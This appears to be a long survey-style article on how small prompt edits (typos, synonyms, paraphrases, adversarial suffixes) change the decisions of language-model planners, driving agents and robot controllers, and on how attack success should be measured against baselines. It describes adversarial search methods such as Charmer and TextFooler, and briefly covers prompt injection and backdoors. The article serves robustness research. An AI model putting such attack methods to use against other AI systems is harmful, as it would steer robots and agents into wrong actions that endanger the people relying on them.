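# How small changes to a prompt affect the decisions of language models that plan and act

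## Language models as decision-makers and what counts as a small change to their prompt

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The text given to the model is the prompt, and the text it adds is the output. In a chatbot the output is a reply, but it can also be a decision, such as "decelerate" after a description of the traffic ahead, or a numbered list of steps after a request to clear the table. Engineers have connected language models to driving simulators, household robots and business software that act on such outputs.

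Older planning software takes its input in a fixed notation, but a language model takes ordinary language, where one request can be worded in many ways. "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table" mean the same thing to a person but are different inputs to the model. In *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) observe that a chatbot will usually name the capital of France however the question is phrased, yet similarly slight rewordings made their robots fail. They attribute this to the coupling of words to camera images and movements. That is probably only part of the explanation, because text-only models that just choose between fixed options also change their decisions after harmless edits, as Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecisionRobust*, a set of robustness tests for such models.

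### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a row of values called the token's vector. Most tokenizers give common words their own token and split rarer ones (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). OpenAI estimates that an English token averages about four characters. Capitals and spaces count too, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens.

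A typical tokenizer splits the instruction "switch on the stove" into four tokens, one per word. If the user types "stvoe", the vocabulary probably has no such entry, so the tokenizer has to build the word from fragments, perhaps "st", "vo" and "e" (the split varies between tokenizers). *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is a single token but becomes "de", "vel" and "oment" without its "p". A person barely notices the typo, but the model no longer receives the word's usual token and has to recover the word from the fragments and the surrounding text.

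A synonym also changes the token sequence. "Switch on the hot plate" contains only common tokens, and in a kitchen with one cooking appliance it means the same as an instruction to turn on the stove. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, gave both versions to π0.5, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. It turned the stove on 100% of the time when the instruction said "stove" and 2% of the time when it said "hot plate".

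Not every change of tokens is dangerous. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, on Chinese questions split into single characters, which changed the tokens but not the text. The model's score fell from 77.8 to 74.2 on a general knowledge test and from 78.8 to 76.8 on school mathematics. Typos reduce accuracy in both larger and smaller models, but less in larger ones, according to *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025).

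### Four kinds of system

The simplest arrangement is a model that picks one option from a list. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines a class of models that receive a description of a state and one or more questions, each with its own list of permitted answers, and return a probability for every answer without writing any text. The commercial example is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A program might use it to choose a tool or to send a customer's message to the right department. The prompt consists of an instruction, an observation (such as the customer's message) and the question with its options. Lan and colleagues test meaning-preserving edits by changing designated parts of the observation and leaving the instruction alone. This is realistic because strangers write customer messages and web pages but can rarely change the instruction. The options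 can also change, and Tang and Zheng cite earlier studies in which the wording and order of the options shifted a model's probabilities.

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, put language models in control of a car on a simulated highway, where each decision changes the next situation. At time step t, the simulator holds the true state of all the cars. A filter can remove parts of this state and add noise to the rest, producing the observation o_t. A generator G combines o_t with a group of settings b into the prompt, x_t = G(o_t, b), and the model chooses one of five actions: merge left, merge right, idle, accelerate or decelerate. The settings b determine the order of details in the prompt, whether it includes worked examples, and whether its standing instructions call for conservative or aggressive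 driving.

Only some of these changes affect which action is right. Reordering the details should make no difference. Removing a speed reading might, because a driver who cannot tell how fast the car ahead is going has good reason to slow down. Asking for aggressive driving changes the request itself.

A planner writes a whole sequence of actions. For household robots, the prompt typically combines a goal with a list of the objects in the room. *LLM-Planner* (2022) describes a prompt with six parts: an introduction to the task, the goal, step-by-step instructions, a list of plans, the list of objects and a retrieval message. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models*, leave the goal and object list unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, a string of extra tokens that a computer search has optimised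 to disrupt the plan.

Planning puzzles offer a stricter setting, because a program can check the answer. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) specify a puzzle by a set of actions, a set of objects, a set of predicates (properties and relations such as "is holding"), a starting state s₀ and a goal g. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can take place, and effects, which change the state. A valid plan is a sequence of actions (a₁, …, a_T) that leads from s₀ to a state satisfying g. They edit the names. If an unrelated word replaces "pick up" throughout the prompt, including in the definitions, the puzzle is exactly as solvable as before, and a conventional planning program would solve it as easily.

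The fourth kind, the vision-language-action model or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The instruction is often the only text a user supplies, and a template may wrap it in a question. In an example from *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a request to put the cream cheese in the basket reaches the model as a question that opens with "What action should the robot take". A small change to the prompt can therefore affect the verb, the names and attributes of the objects, or the text added around them. The images can also be tampered with, but that is a separate line of research.

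### How small is small?

Wu and colleagues give a formal definition. Let i be the original instruction, i′ an edited version, d(i′, i) a measure of the distance between them and ε a limit. The perturbation set is then

Ω(i) = { i′ : d(i′, i) ≤ ε },

in words, all the edited instructions that lie within distance ε of the original. The worst of them is the i′ that minimises

Σ_t log P(a_t | s_t, h_t, i′),

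where a_t is the correct action at step t, s_t the state and h_t the history so far. This is the edit under which the model gives the correct actions the lowest probability. Without the limit the exercise would be empty, because anyone can make a robot fetch the wrong object by asking for the wrong object.

The formula leaves the choice of d open, and that choice matters a great deal. The table compares three changes to "switch on the stove", counting each inserted, deleted or replaced character as one edit and assuming the one-token-per-word split above.

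| Edited instruction | Character edits | Change in tokens | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch on the stvoe | 2 | one token becomes several | the same |
| switch on the hot plate | 7 | one token becomes two | the same, if there is one appliance |
| switch off the stove | 2 | one token replaces another | the opposite |

A limit of two character edits allows the typo and the reversal but excludes the synonym. Counting tokens is no better, because the reversal is then the smallest of the three edits. Experiments face the same problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests VLAs on a range of edits that includes synonyms, more abstract words and wrong directions. Changing a direction word is a minimal edit, but a robot that ignores the change has failed to follow its instruction, whereas it should ignore a change to a synonym.

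Ideally, we would measure the size of a prompt change by how much it changes the meaning, but nobody has a reliable way to do this. Renamed puzzles show that even the concept of distance in meaning is unclear. Obadinma and Zhu reward their renaming program for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. The edit is very large when compared word by word, but the task and the correct plan stay the same apart from the names.

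So a small distance alone cannot show that a changed decision is a mistake. The experiment also needs a label check, an independent test that the correct answer is still the same after the edit. Lan and colleagues have two other language models answer each edited question without access to the reference answer, and discard the edit unless both models give that answer. For wording edits, they also compare the two texts and add a human review, which is useful because both models can make the same mistake.

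### Level, access and aim

Researchers sort edits by the size of the unit they alter. Character edits are typos, swapped letters and inserted symbols. Token edits replace, add or remove a word or word piece, and include adversarial suffixes, which can be long. Clause edits rephrase a sentence, reorder details or insert a true but irrelevant remark. *STRONG-VLA* inserts descriptions of objects that play no part in the task, and also repeats the instruction in paraphrase. The size of the unit is a poor guide to how much an edit changes a model's decisions. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that the classic edits to the form of a single text barely change Jev's decisions, whereas Lan and colleagues changed many of them by using a search that adapted the edits to Jev's responses.

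That difference is partly one of access. In a white-box test, the researcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how the output would shift if a given token were different. These estimates guide the search. In a black-box test, the researcher sees only the outputs. Researchers use these terms loosely for cases in between. Lan and colleagues, for example, use the probabilities that the model attaches to its options, without weights or gradients, which is still more than a user who sees only the final choice would have. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing which language model a robot uses but not its motor controllers. White-box results are best read as a worst case, while a black-box success is closer to what an outsider or an unlucky choice of wording could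 cause.

An attack may be targeted, aimed at one particular wrong output, or untargeted, aimed at any wrong output. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate on the same cases. Even untargeted attacks are serious for robots. Wu and colleagues stress that a single changed action can disrupt the rest of the movement, and the attacker need not have planned where it ends up.

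### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

Three other problems also involve altered text and are easy to confuse with this one. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection places a command in material that the model should treat as information, such as a line in a web page telling it which answer to select. A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants during training, so that the model behaves normally until a certain word or scene appears. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) planted such triggers in driving and household models in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*.

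A meaning-preserving edit adds no forbidden request or new command and does not tamper with the model. The correct decision stays the same, and an error means the model has missed it. Papers do not always separate these kinds of change. *STRONG-VLA* counts a prefix telling the robot to ignore its instruction as a perturbation, though by the definitions here it is an injection. The distinction matters because a model can resist one kind of change and fail under the other. In tests by Lan and colleagues, a small model, GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M, had the lowest error rate under meaning-preserving edits, failing on 11.4% of the edited cases it had previously got right, but injected commands steered it to the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of cases.

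### When later steps depend on earlier ones

A misrouted customer message is one mistake. A robot that picks up the wrong cup carries the mistake into everything it does next.

Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the chance of error per decision is 3%, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A prompt edit that lowers accuracy on single decisions from 99% to 97% therefore more than doubles the share of runs with an error, even though a drop of two percentage points looks like noise.

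Real errors are not independent. A reworded instruction usually stays in the prompt for the whole run, so some wordings fail nearly every time and others hardly ever. A wrong action also takes the system into situations unlike those it learned from, where it makes more mistakes. Wu and colleagues put an upper bound on this effect by assuming that after the first error, which occurs with probability δ per step, every remaining step may be wrong too. Over T steps, the bound grows roughly in proportion to δT². They call it a probability, but it can exceed 1 and makes better sense as an expected number of wrong steps. With δ at 1% and T at 20, the bound is about 2 wrong steps, compared with 0.2 if errors did not spread.

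However, many robots observe the result of each action and can try again, so an error need not be final. How the two tendencies balance has to be measured. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives a rough indication. It reports that Jev scored 95–99% on four standard tests of single choices but completed 35% of the unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household game in which it had to choose every step. A model that took twenty steps at 95% accuracy, with no chance to recover, would succeed almost as often, 36% of the time. The match proves little, because the game also requires planning, which the single-choice tests do not, and its tasks vary in length. Tang and Zheng conclude only that accuracy per step is a weak guide to success on the whole task.

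## How decision quality is scored and against which baselines

To test whether a prompt edit made a planner worse, researchers score its plans before and after the edit. The usual score is the task success rate, the share of tasks in which the plan or the robot reaches the goal. This rate doesn't show why the other tasks failed, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers calculate it and which baseline they use.

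### Scoring a plan

A symbolic verifier, the kind of program that checks planning puzzles, works for any task with exact rules. It steps through the plan and rejects it at the first action whose preconditions do not hold. If the fridge is closed, for example, it rejects the plan "walk to the fridge, take out the milk, put the milk on the table" at the second step, though the plan looks fine to a person.

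*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) scored 18 language models on simulated household tasks and reported two rates. Execution success is the share of plans in which the simulator could carry out every action, and task success is the share that reached the goal. In BEHAVIOR, a simulator whose tasks take 14.6 steps on average, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote executable plans for 53% of tasks and reached the goal in 47%. Most of the failures came from missing steps, such as opening a closed fridge, which affected 36% of tasks. Steps in the wrong order affected 9%. The paper also gives partial credit for the share of the goal's conditions that a plan satisfies.

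Comparing a plan with one reference plan is simpler but much less reliable. If a task requires an apple in each of two jars, it does not matter which apple goes where. Because such choices multiply, BEHAVIOR tasks have over 4,000 acceptable versions of the goal on average. A prompt edit that moves the model from the reference plan to another good plan would wrongly appear to make its decisions worse.

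A verifier is reliable only if its rules are accurate. In a further test, Li and colleagues had the models write the preconditions and effects themselves and then ran a conventional planning program on them. The rules that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote for VirtualHome, the second simulator, scored only 34.1 out of 100 for agreement with rules written by experts, yet the program found a plan with them in 91.9% of cases. Rules that leave out obstacles make it easy to find a plan, but that plan may fail in the actual simulator.

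A plan can also reach its goal while breaking a rule that should hold throughout, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. These constraint violations need a separate measure, usually the share of runs with at least one violation. Li and colleagues write goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Their version can express "eventually" and "then" but has no operator for "always". It therefore cannot express a rule like "never carry a drink over the laptop", and a plan that breaks this rule can still get full marks.

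The length of the action sequence shows whether an edit makes a system take detours, but averages that include failed runs can mislead. *EMAC+* (Ao, Salim and Khan, 2025) reports average steps on 134 household tasks. Systems that solved no task of a given type average exactly 30.0 steps on it, so a failed run evidently counts as 30. InstructBLIP, a model that works from images, solved 22% of tasks and averaged 26.2 steps. The paper's own system, also called EMAC+, solved 88% and averaged 17.5. Without the failed runs, InstructBLIP needed about 13 steps per solved task and EMAC+ about 16. InstructBLIP's figure is probably lower because it solved only the easier tasks. Step counts before and after an edit are therefore comparable only on tasks the system solved both times.

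Error counts raise a similar problem when planning methods call the model different numbers of times. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed inessential details from household instructions and counted faulty planner outputs, invalid actions and empty plans. With the original instructions, ReAct, which consults the model again after each action, had an error count of 140.75, while ProgPrompt, which writes the plan as a program, had 13.35. Qu and colleagues point out that ReAct calls the model far more often, so the two methods should be compared on errors per call.

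Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, so one prompt can lead to different decisions. Consistency is the chance that two runs of the same prompt agree. If the model chooses option a with probability p_a, consistency is Σ_a p_a². A driving model that brakes in 90% of runs and accelerates in 10% has a consistency of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Consistency is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct decision, but a model that wrongly accelerates every time gets a perfect score.

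### One experiment, five numbers

Suppose a planner solves 80 of 100 tasks with the clean prompt and 50 after an edit. Of those 50, 45 are among the original 80 and 5 are tasks it had failed before, so the edit turned 35 successes into failures and 5 failures into successes. All the figures in this table describe this result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop in task success | 80 − 50 | 30 points |
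| Relative drop | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| New failures, over all tasks | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| New failures, over tasks solved clean | 35 / 80 | 43.8% |
| All failures after the edit | 50 / 100 | 50% |

Any of the last three could be reported as the attack success rate (ASR). The 50% is the least defensible, because 15 of those tasks had failed anyway. Lan and colleagues and *JevAdvBench* both divide by the number of tasks solved without the attack, which gives 43.8% here. ASR also depends on whether success means causing any wrong answer or a specific one. When Lan and colleagues injected commands into a task where Jev scores a robot arm's progress, 70.6% of its correct scores became wrong, which is the untargeted ASR. The targeted ASR was zero, because Jev never gave the score specified in the command.

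Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, call the relative drop the performance drop rate:

PDR = 1 − (score with the edited prompt) / (score with the clean prompt).

Reporting the relative drop in score allows comparison between tasks with different scoring scales, but it makes weak models look fragile. A drop of 5 points is 5.6% for a model that starts at 90 and 50% for one that starts at 10. The six systems in VAGUEBENCH lost an average of 7.97 points of task success, which Qu and colleagues present in their summary as a relative drop of 19.65%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes 19.65% for percentage points will think the effect is more than twice as large as it is.

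Suppose the researcher runs the unedited prompt a second time, and 10% of the 80 solved tasks fail. Those 8 failures happen without any edit, so only about 27 of the 35 new failures can be attributed to the edit, which lowers the ASR from 43.8% to about 33.8%. The 30-point drop in success rate needs less correction, because a rerun also solves some tasks that failed the first time. If the planner's clean success rate is stable at 80%, a rerun loses about 8 tasks and gains about 8. ASR counts only the losses, because it is measured on tasks the planner solved in one particular run, some of them by luck, so chance can only raise it.

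### Taking the best of many edits

Most attacks try several edits on each task. Lan and colleagues therefore define two rates over the N tasks that the model solved clean. Let K_i be the number of edits tried on task i, and let s_ij be 1 if edit j makes the model fail and 0 otherwise. Then

ASR_sample = (1/N) Σ_i max_j s_ij

ASR_cand = Σ_i Σ_j s_ij / Σ_i K_i.

ASR_sample is the share of tasks on which at least one edit succeeds, and ASR_cand is the share of edits that succeed. If every task has ten edits and exactly one succeeds, ASR_sample is 100% and ASR_cand is 10%. In *JevAdvBench*, whose attacks include injected commands, 46.3% of attacks on correct decisions succeeded, counting each question once per method, but at least one method succeeded on 91.5% of the questions.

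With enough tries, even an edit that does nothing will appear to work. If a decision flips by chance with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one flip in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 10% and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. About 52 of the 80 tasks in the example would count as successful attacks even though no edit had any effect. The problem remains when noise is low. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

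The formula assumes that every task is equally likely to flip. Suppose instead that 16 of the 80 tasks are borderline and fail half the time, while the other 64 never fail. The average flip rate is still 10% per run, but ten tries flip only about 20% of the tasks. So a researcher has to measure the effect by rerunning the clean prompt as many times as the attack had tries. An estimate calculated from a single rerun could be off by a factor of three.

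Giving one attack more tries than another also distorts comparisons between them. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One rewrote the request repeatedly and could collect up to 25 responses, while the other wrapped it in a fictional scenario and got one response. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 when both methods could collect at most five responses. The change also reduced rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one, which are different measures however many patients take part.

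A second safeguard is to test the winning edit again in fresh runs. *JevAdvBench* sends each final edit three more times and counts a success only if at least two answers are wrong. This matters even for Jev, which gave a wrong answer in only 0.17% of repeated clean calls. Most of the attacks that insert text may use up to 96 queries per question, and at a 0.17% error rate, chance alone would produce at least one wrong answer in 96 queries about 15% of the time. The fresh calls filter out nearly all of these chance errors. *The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends stating how many repeated evaluations an attack has to pass, since its ASR can fall sharply when that number rises from one to ten.

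With chance largely excluded, the success rate still depends on the strength of the search. On the same 465 question-method pairs, the first edit proposed to Jev succeeded in 13.1% of cases and the full search in 43.2%. The 13.1% rate is a better estimate of the effect of one careless or hostile message, while the 43.2% rate applies to an attacker who can query the model repeatedly and watch its probabilities change.

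### The baselines a sound test needs

Each baseline in this table removes one rival explanation for a drop.

| Baseline | What the researcher runs | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | the original wording | tasks the model cannot do anyway |
| Clean rerun | the original wording again, as often as the attack had tries | flips by chance |
| Random edit | changes of the same size in the same places, chosen at random | damage that any disturbance would do |
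| Ordinary paraphrase | a rewording made without feedback from the model | failures that normal users would also cause |
| Instruction removed | the same task with the instruction left blank | success that never depended on the instruction |

Few studies run all five. Lan and colleagues come close, with eight reruns of each unchanged request and four independent paraphrases. Across 16 groups of tasks, the reruns produced an error on between 0% and 10% of the samples that Jev had answered correctly. The combined attacks had a higher raw ASR than the reruns in every group, but that lead can disappear after the label check, which removes edits that may have changed the right answer. On 30 security incidents, the attacks had a raw ASR of 26.7% and a checked ASR of 10.0%, the same as the reruns. Each 10.0% represents only three incidents, so this result is weak evidence about security incidents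 in general.

Comparing against random edits shows how much of the drop in decision quality comes from the search for harmful edits and how much comes from changing the prompt at all. If replacing any five tokens lowers the score as much as replacing five chosen by the search, the model is sensitive to noise and the search added nothing to the effect. A random replacement can also delete the one word that identifies the right object, so these edits, too, need a check that the original label is still correct.

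Testing the planner with a blank instruction gives a baseline for how much the instruction contributes. Suppose the planner in the example still solves 40 tasks this way, because in most of the test kitchens there is only one sensible thing to do. The instruction then accounts for 40 of the 80 tasks the planner originally solved, and the edit, which reduced the total to 50, lost 30 of those 40. That is three quarters of the instruction's contribution, a much larger loss than the 37.5% relative drop suggests. If the planner instead solved 78 tasks with a blank instruction, the instruction would be barely needed, and the edit would have done harm beyond hiding it. The later section on models that control robots directly covers whether robots use their instructions at all.

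### Three things called a text-only baseline

Researchers use the phrase "text-only baseline" for three different comparisons.

**The same edits on ordinary language tasks.** This comparison can show whether a weakness belongs to the language model in general or appears only when the model plans. *PromptRobust* is an early example. Zhu and colleagues edited the instructions for tasks such as judging sentiment, translating and solving mathematical problems, using 13 datasets and 4,788 edited prompts. One instruction serves every item in a dataset, so a single bad edit can spoil hundreds of answers. Replacing words with synonyms or near-synonyms cost 31–33% of the clean score on average, typos 17–21%, and irrelevant text at the end 11–12%. (The paper's introduction gives 39% for word edits, its results section 33%.)

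Losses varied widely between models, from 69% for Vicuna-13B to 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is probably too low, because searching for edits against it cost too much and Zhu and colleagues reused the ones they had found for ChatGPT. Their choice of clean prompts tends to make the losses look larger. They wrote ten prompts of each type and attacked the three that scored best, which owe part of their scores to luck, so almost any rewording would tend to do worse. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

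A drop on a language task is hard to compare with a drop in planning. In the previous section's 20-step example, the edit lowers accuracy on single decisions by 2% but the share of error-free runs by a third. The larger drop does not show that planning makes the model more sensitive to wording, because the 2% loss compounds over the 20 steps.

One baseline describes the same task without images, to test whether a system fails because it misreads the scene or because it plans badly. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written list of objects, their states and their relations, so it didn't have to interpret images, and it still failed on more than half of the BEHAVIOR tasks. Planning alone is hard enough to cause most of those failures.

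Ao and colleagues compared text-based and image-based systems in ALFWorld, a text game with a matching 3D version. The best text-based system, Reflexion, solved 91% of tasks, while four image-based models trained on recorded demonstrations solved between 4% and 22%. Image input alone doesn't explain this gap, because EMAC+ also works from images and solved 88%, more than ReAct solved from text (54%). EMAC+ learned from a language model that read the text version of the same scenes and corrected its actions. The systems also differ in model, training and number of attempts, and Reflexion writes notes on its failures to use in later attempts. A cleaner comparison would test the same model with text and with images and change nothing else.

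Ao and colleagues also added noise by replacing random tokens in the text descriptions and cropping or replacing random parts of the images. As the noise increased, Reflexion's performance fell more than EMAC+'s. They conclude that the part of the model that processes images filters out noise. That may be so, but the same noise rate does not disturb text and images equally. One replaced token can erase the name of the object the robot needs, whereas an image with a corner missing may still show the object. The results fit the view that text-based planners owe some of their success to unrealistically clean descriptions, but they don't establish whether text or image input is more fragile.

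Some tests change only the words of an instruction and leave the system's images as they are. VAGUEBENCH does this with 1,303 pairs of instructions, each of which three people unanimously judged to ask for the same thing. A drop in performance between the two versions shows that wording is enough to cause failure, but the language model may not be at fault. The system may understand both sentences and fail to connect one of them to what the camera shows. Qu and colleagues saw this kind of failure on a real robot arm. Told to put "the two earphones from red and blue cubes" on the table, the arm succeeded in 5 of 10 trials. Told to put the earphones on the table, it succeeded in 1 of 10, mostly because it could not pick out the right objects. With so few trials, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven even if the wording made no difference.

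## Word and sentence edits that change a single decision

Models that pick one answer from a fixed list are the easiest to test, because the answer is either right or wrong and no later step can undo or repeat a mistake. Lan and colleagues tested such models on tasks from public Jev applications and standard datasets. The model returns a choice between options, a yes-or-no judgment or a score on a scale. The tasks include picking the software function that fits a user's request, choosing a manoeuvre for a simulated car, and judging whether a robot arm has a secure grasp. The set also includes two plain-language tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and answering general-knowledge questions.

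### How the searches find an edit

Lan and colleagues ran eight text-editing methods and one method for sensor readings. The text methods use Jev's probabilities, so they can detect when an edit has made the correct answer less likely, even before the decision changes.

Two methods edit characters. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, describe the stronger one, Charmer. Let f_k(S) be the model's score for option k on text S, and let y be the correct option. Charmer looks for the edit that maximises

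max_{k≠y} f_k(S) − f_y(S),

which is the lead of the best wrong option over the right one. When the lead rises above zero, the decision is wrong.

A 50-character text has 101 places for a one-character edit (the 50 characters and the 51 gaps around them). With an alphabet of 100 characters, plus deletion, that allows up to 10,201 edits. Charmer avoids trying them all by first putting a space in each place and measuring how much the lead grows. It then tries every character in only the most sensitive places, keeps the best edit, and repeats until the decision changes. With ten sensitive places, the first edit takes about 1,100 queries.

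In one of Lan and colleagues' cases, Charmer changed "awful" to "aiful" in a review that called a film "god awful", and Jev's probability for "negative" fell from 100% to 12%.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. It deletes each word w from the text X in turn and measures the fall in the correct answer's probability F_y:

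I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w).

The score has an extra term if the deletion alone changes the decision. Starting with the word that has the largest I, TextFooler collects up to 50 words with similar vectors. It drops those that are a different part of speech and those that change the sentence too much, as measured by a separate similarity model. If any of the remaining words change the decision, TextFooler picks the one of these that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it picks the word that most lowers the probability of the correct answer and moves on to the word with the next-largest I.

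Which words an edit replaces matters greatly. By replacing about 17% of the words in film reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model, from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The other word method, SememePSO, comes from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). It replaces words with others that share basic units of meaning, and improves a population of edited sentences at once. Three sentence methods paraphrase or restructure the text, and a fourth adds a distracting remark from a fixed list.

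The sensor method changes readings such as speed, distance and signal status. It changes numbers only within set bounds and updates any summary that repeats a reading. For example, if the car ahead is 41 metres away instead of 40, the right manoeuvre is probably the same.

On the four datasets where Lan and colleagues ran all eight text methods, Charmer averaged 5,756 queries per sample, SememePSO 2,027, TextFooler 329, and the sentence methods between 11 and 16.

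### How many decisions changed

The searches produced 10,093 candidate edits for 1,332 samples. A sample is one input with one question in one answer format, so a film review posed both as a choice and as a yes-or-no question counts as two samples. Jev answered 1,119 samples correctly without edits. On 69.7% of these, at least one edit made it answer wrongly. Counting only edits that passed the label check, the figure is 36.6%.

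Lan and colleagues then gave the same edits to five other decision models (KEV, AutoTrust, OpenJEV, Bosun and Liquid D1) without further search. The edits changed 39% to 52% of each model's correct decisions before the check and 12% to 23% after it. Bosun had the lowest rate of the five before the check (38.9%) and the highest after it (22.5%).

The searches looked for Jev's weak spots in particular, so these figures do not show that Jev is weaker than the other models. For example, among samples for which one of Charmer's edits passed the check, Charmer changed 93.1% of Jev's decisions but 13–28% of the other models' decisions. A search aimed at KEV would probably change many more of KEV's decisions.

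Reruns and ordinary rewording explain very little of the effect. Across all 16 task groups combined, the eight reruns produced an error on about 1.4% of the samples Jev had answered correctly. The four independent paraphrases changed the answer on 3.1%, or 1.2% after the label check. After that check, the combined attacks succeeded more often than the paraphrases in every group. In *JevAdvBench*, the first wording edit proposed for each question also succeeded in only 0.8% of cases. A user who words a request slightly differently is therefore unlikely to change Jev's decision.

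The size of the search makes a large difference even within one type of edit. *JevAdvBench* allowed up to 1,024 queries for character edits and changed 24.1% of decisions. On the four datasets where Lan and colleagues ran Charmer, which had no comparable limit, it changed between 28% and 59% after the check. The datasets and checks also differ, so the size of the search explains only part of the difference.

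Whether an edit succeeds also depends on the answer format. Lan and colleagues took edits they had found while Jev was choosing from a list and tested them with the same question in yes-or-no form. The share of edits that succeeded fell from 28.7% to 20.3%.

### What the label check can and cannot establish

Some check is necessary, because synonym searches often change the question. TextFooler changed 83.8% of Jev's answers to general-knowledge questions before the check and 6.9% after it. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a method that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a text whose sentiment the model had to judge. Jin and colleagues mention an edit from "kid" to "girl", which is harmless in a film review but matters if the question is whether a sentence about a running kid proves that a girl is running.

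People find many such errors when asked to check. Jin and colleagues reported that human labels for original and edited texts agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on questions of whether one sentence follows from another. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that, according to human judges, the correct label survived in only 59% of the texts edited by the paper's own method and 50% of those edited by a rival. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges found that only 7% of edited texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. That attack filled gaps with words that fit the context, which can include antonyms.

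*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that researchers should ask judges whether two texts have the same meaning rather than whether they are "similar", since people may call sentences similar even when one crucial word differs.

Using language models as judges is cheaper, but two models may pass a bad edit because they make the same mistake, or because both remember a well-known exam question and answer the original version. They may also reject a good edit because the question is too hard for them. This seems to have happened with Jev's price forecasts, where the model judges which way a market price will move. The check left 14 of the 61 successful attacks (23%), and two checkers guessing independently between yes and no would both match the reference answer 25% of the time. The check may therefore be little better than guessing on this task, in which case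 the drop in attack success rate from 85.9% to 19.7% is almost no evidence about the quality of the edits.

*JevAdvBench* gives a rough measure of how reliable such reviewers are. Its main reviewers see the reference answer and judge whether it still holds. On about 50 difficult cases, their verdicts matched those of another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, 65–75% of the time. Cohen's kappa for the first reviewer was only 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All the cases were attacks that had already succeeded and passed that reviewer, so agreement on ordinary cases may be higher. No person labelled the 52 cases, so the comparison measures only agreement between language models.

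The 36.6% for Jev is therefore an estimate with errors in both directions, not a lower bound. Humans reviewed only the much smaller set of wording edits that Lan and colleagues selected afterwards.

### Driving and robot-arm decisions compared with plain language

The two plain-language tasks received similar edits, so they can serve as a text-only baseline for the physical ones. The table gives Jev's results. Lan and colleagues ran six of the text methods on all four tasks but don't report a combined rate for the six. The last column therefore gives the possible range of that rate, from the rate of the best single method to the sum of all six rates.

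| Task | Correct without edits | Changed by any method | Changed, after label check | Changed by the six shared methods, after label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98 of 100 | 96.9% | 70.4% | 18–41% |
| General knowledge | 204 of 228 | 99.5% | 52.0% | 12–27% |
| Robot arm | 78 of 120 | 84.6% | 39.7% | 33–40% |
| Driving | 93 of 120 | 15.1% | 9.7% | 1% |

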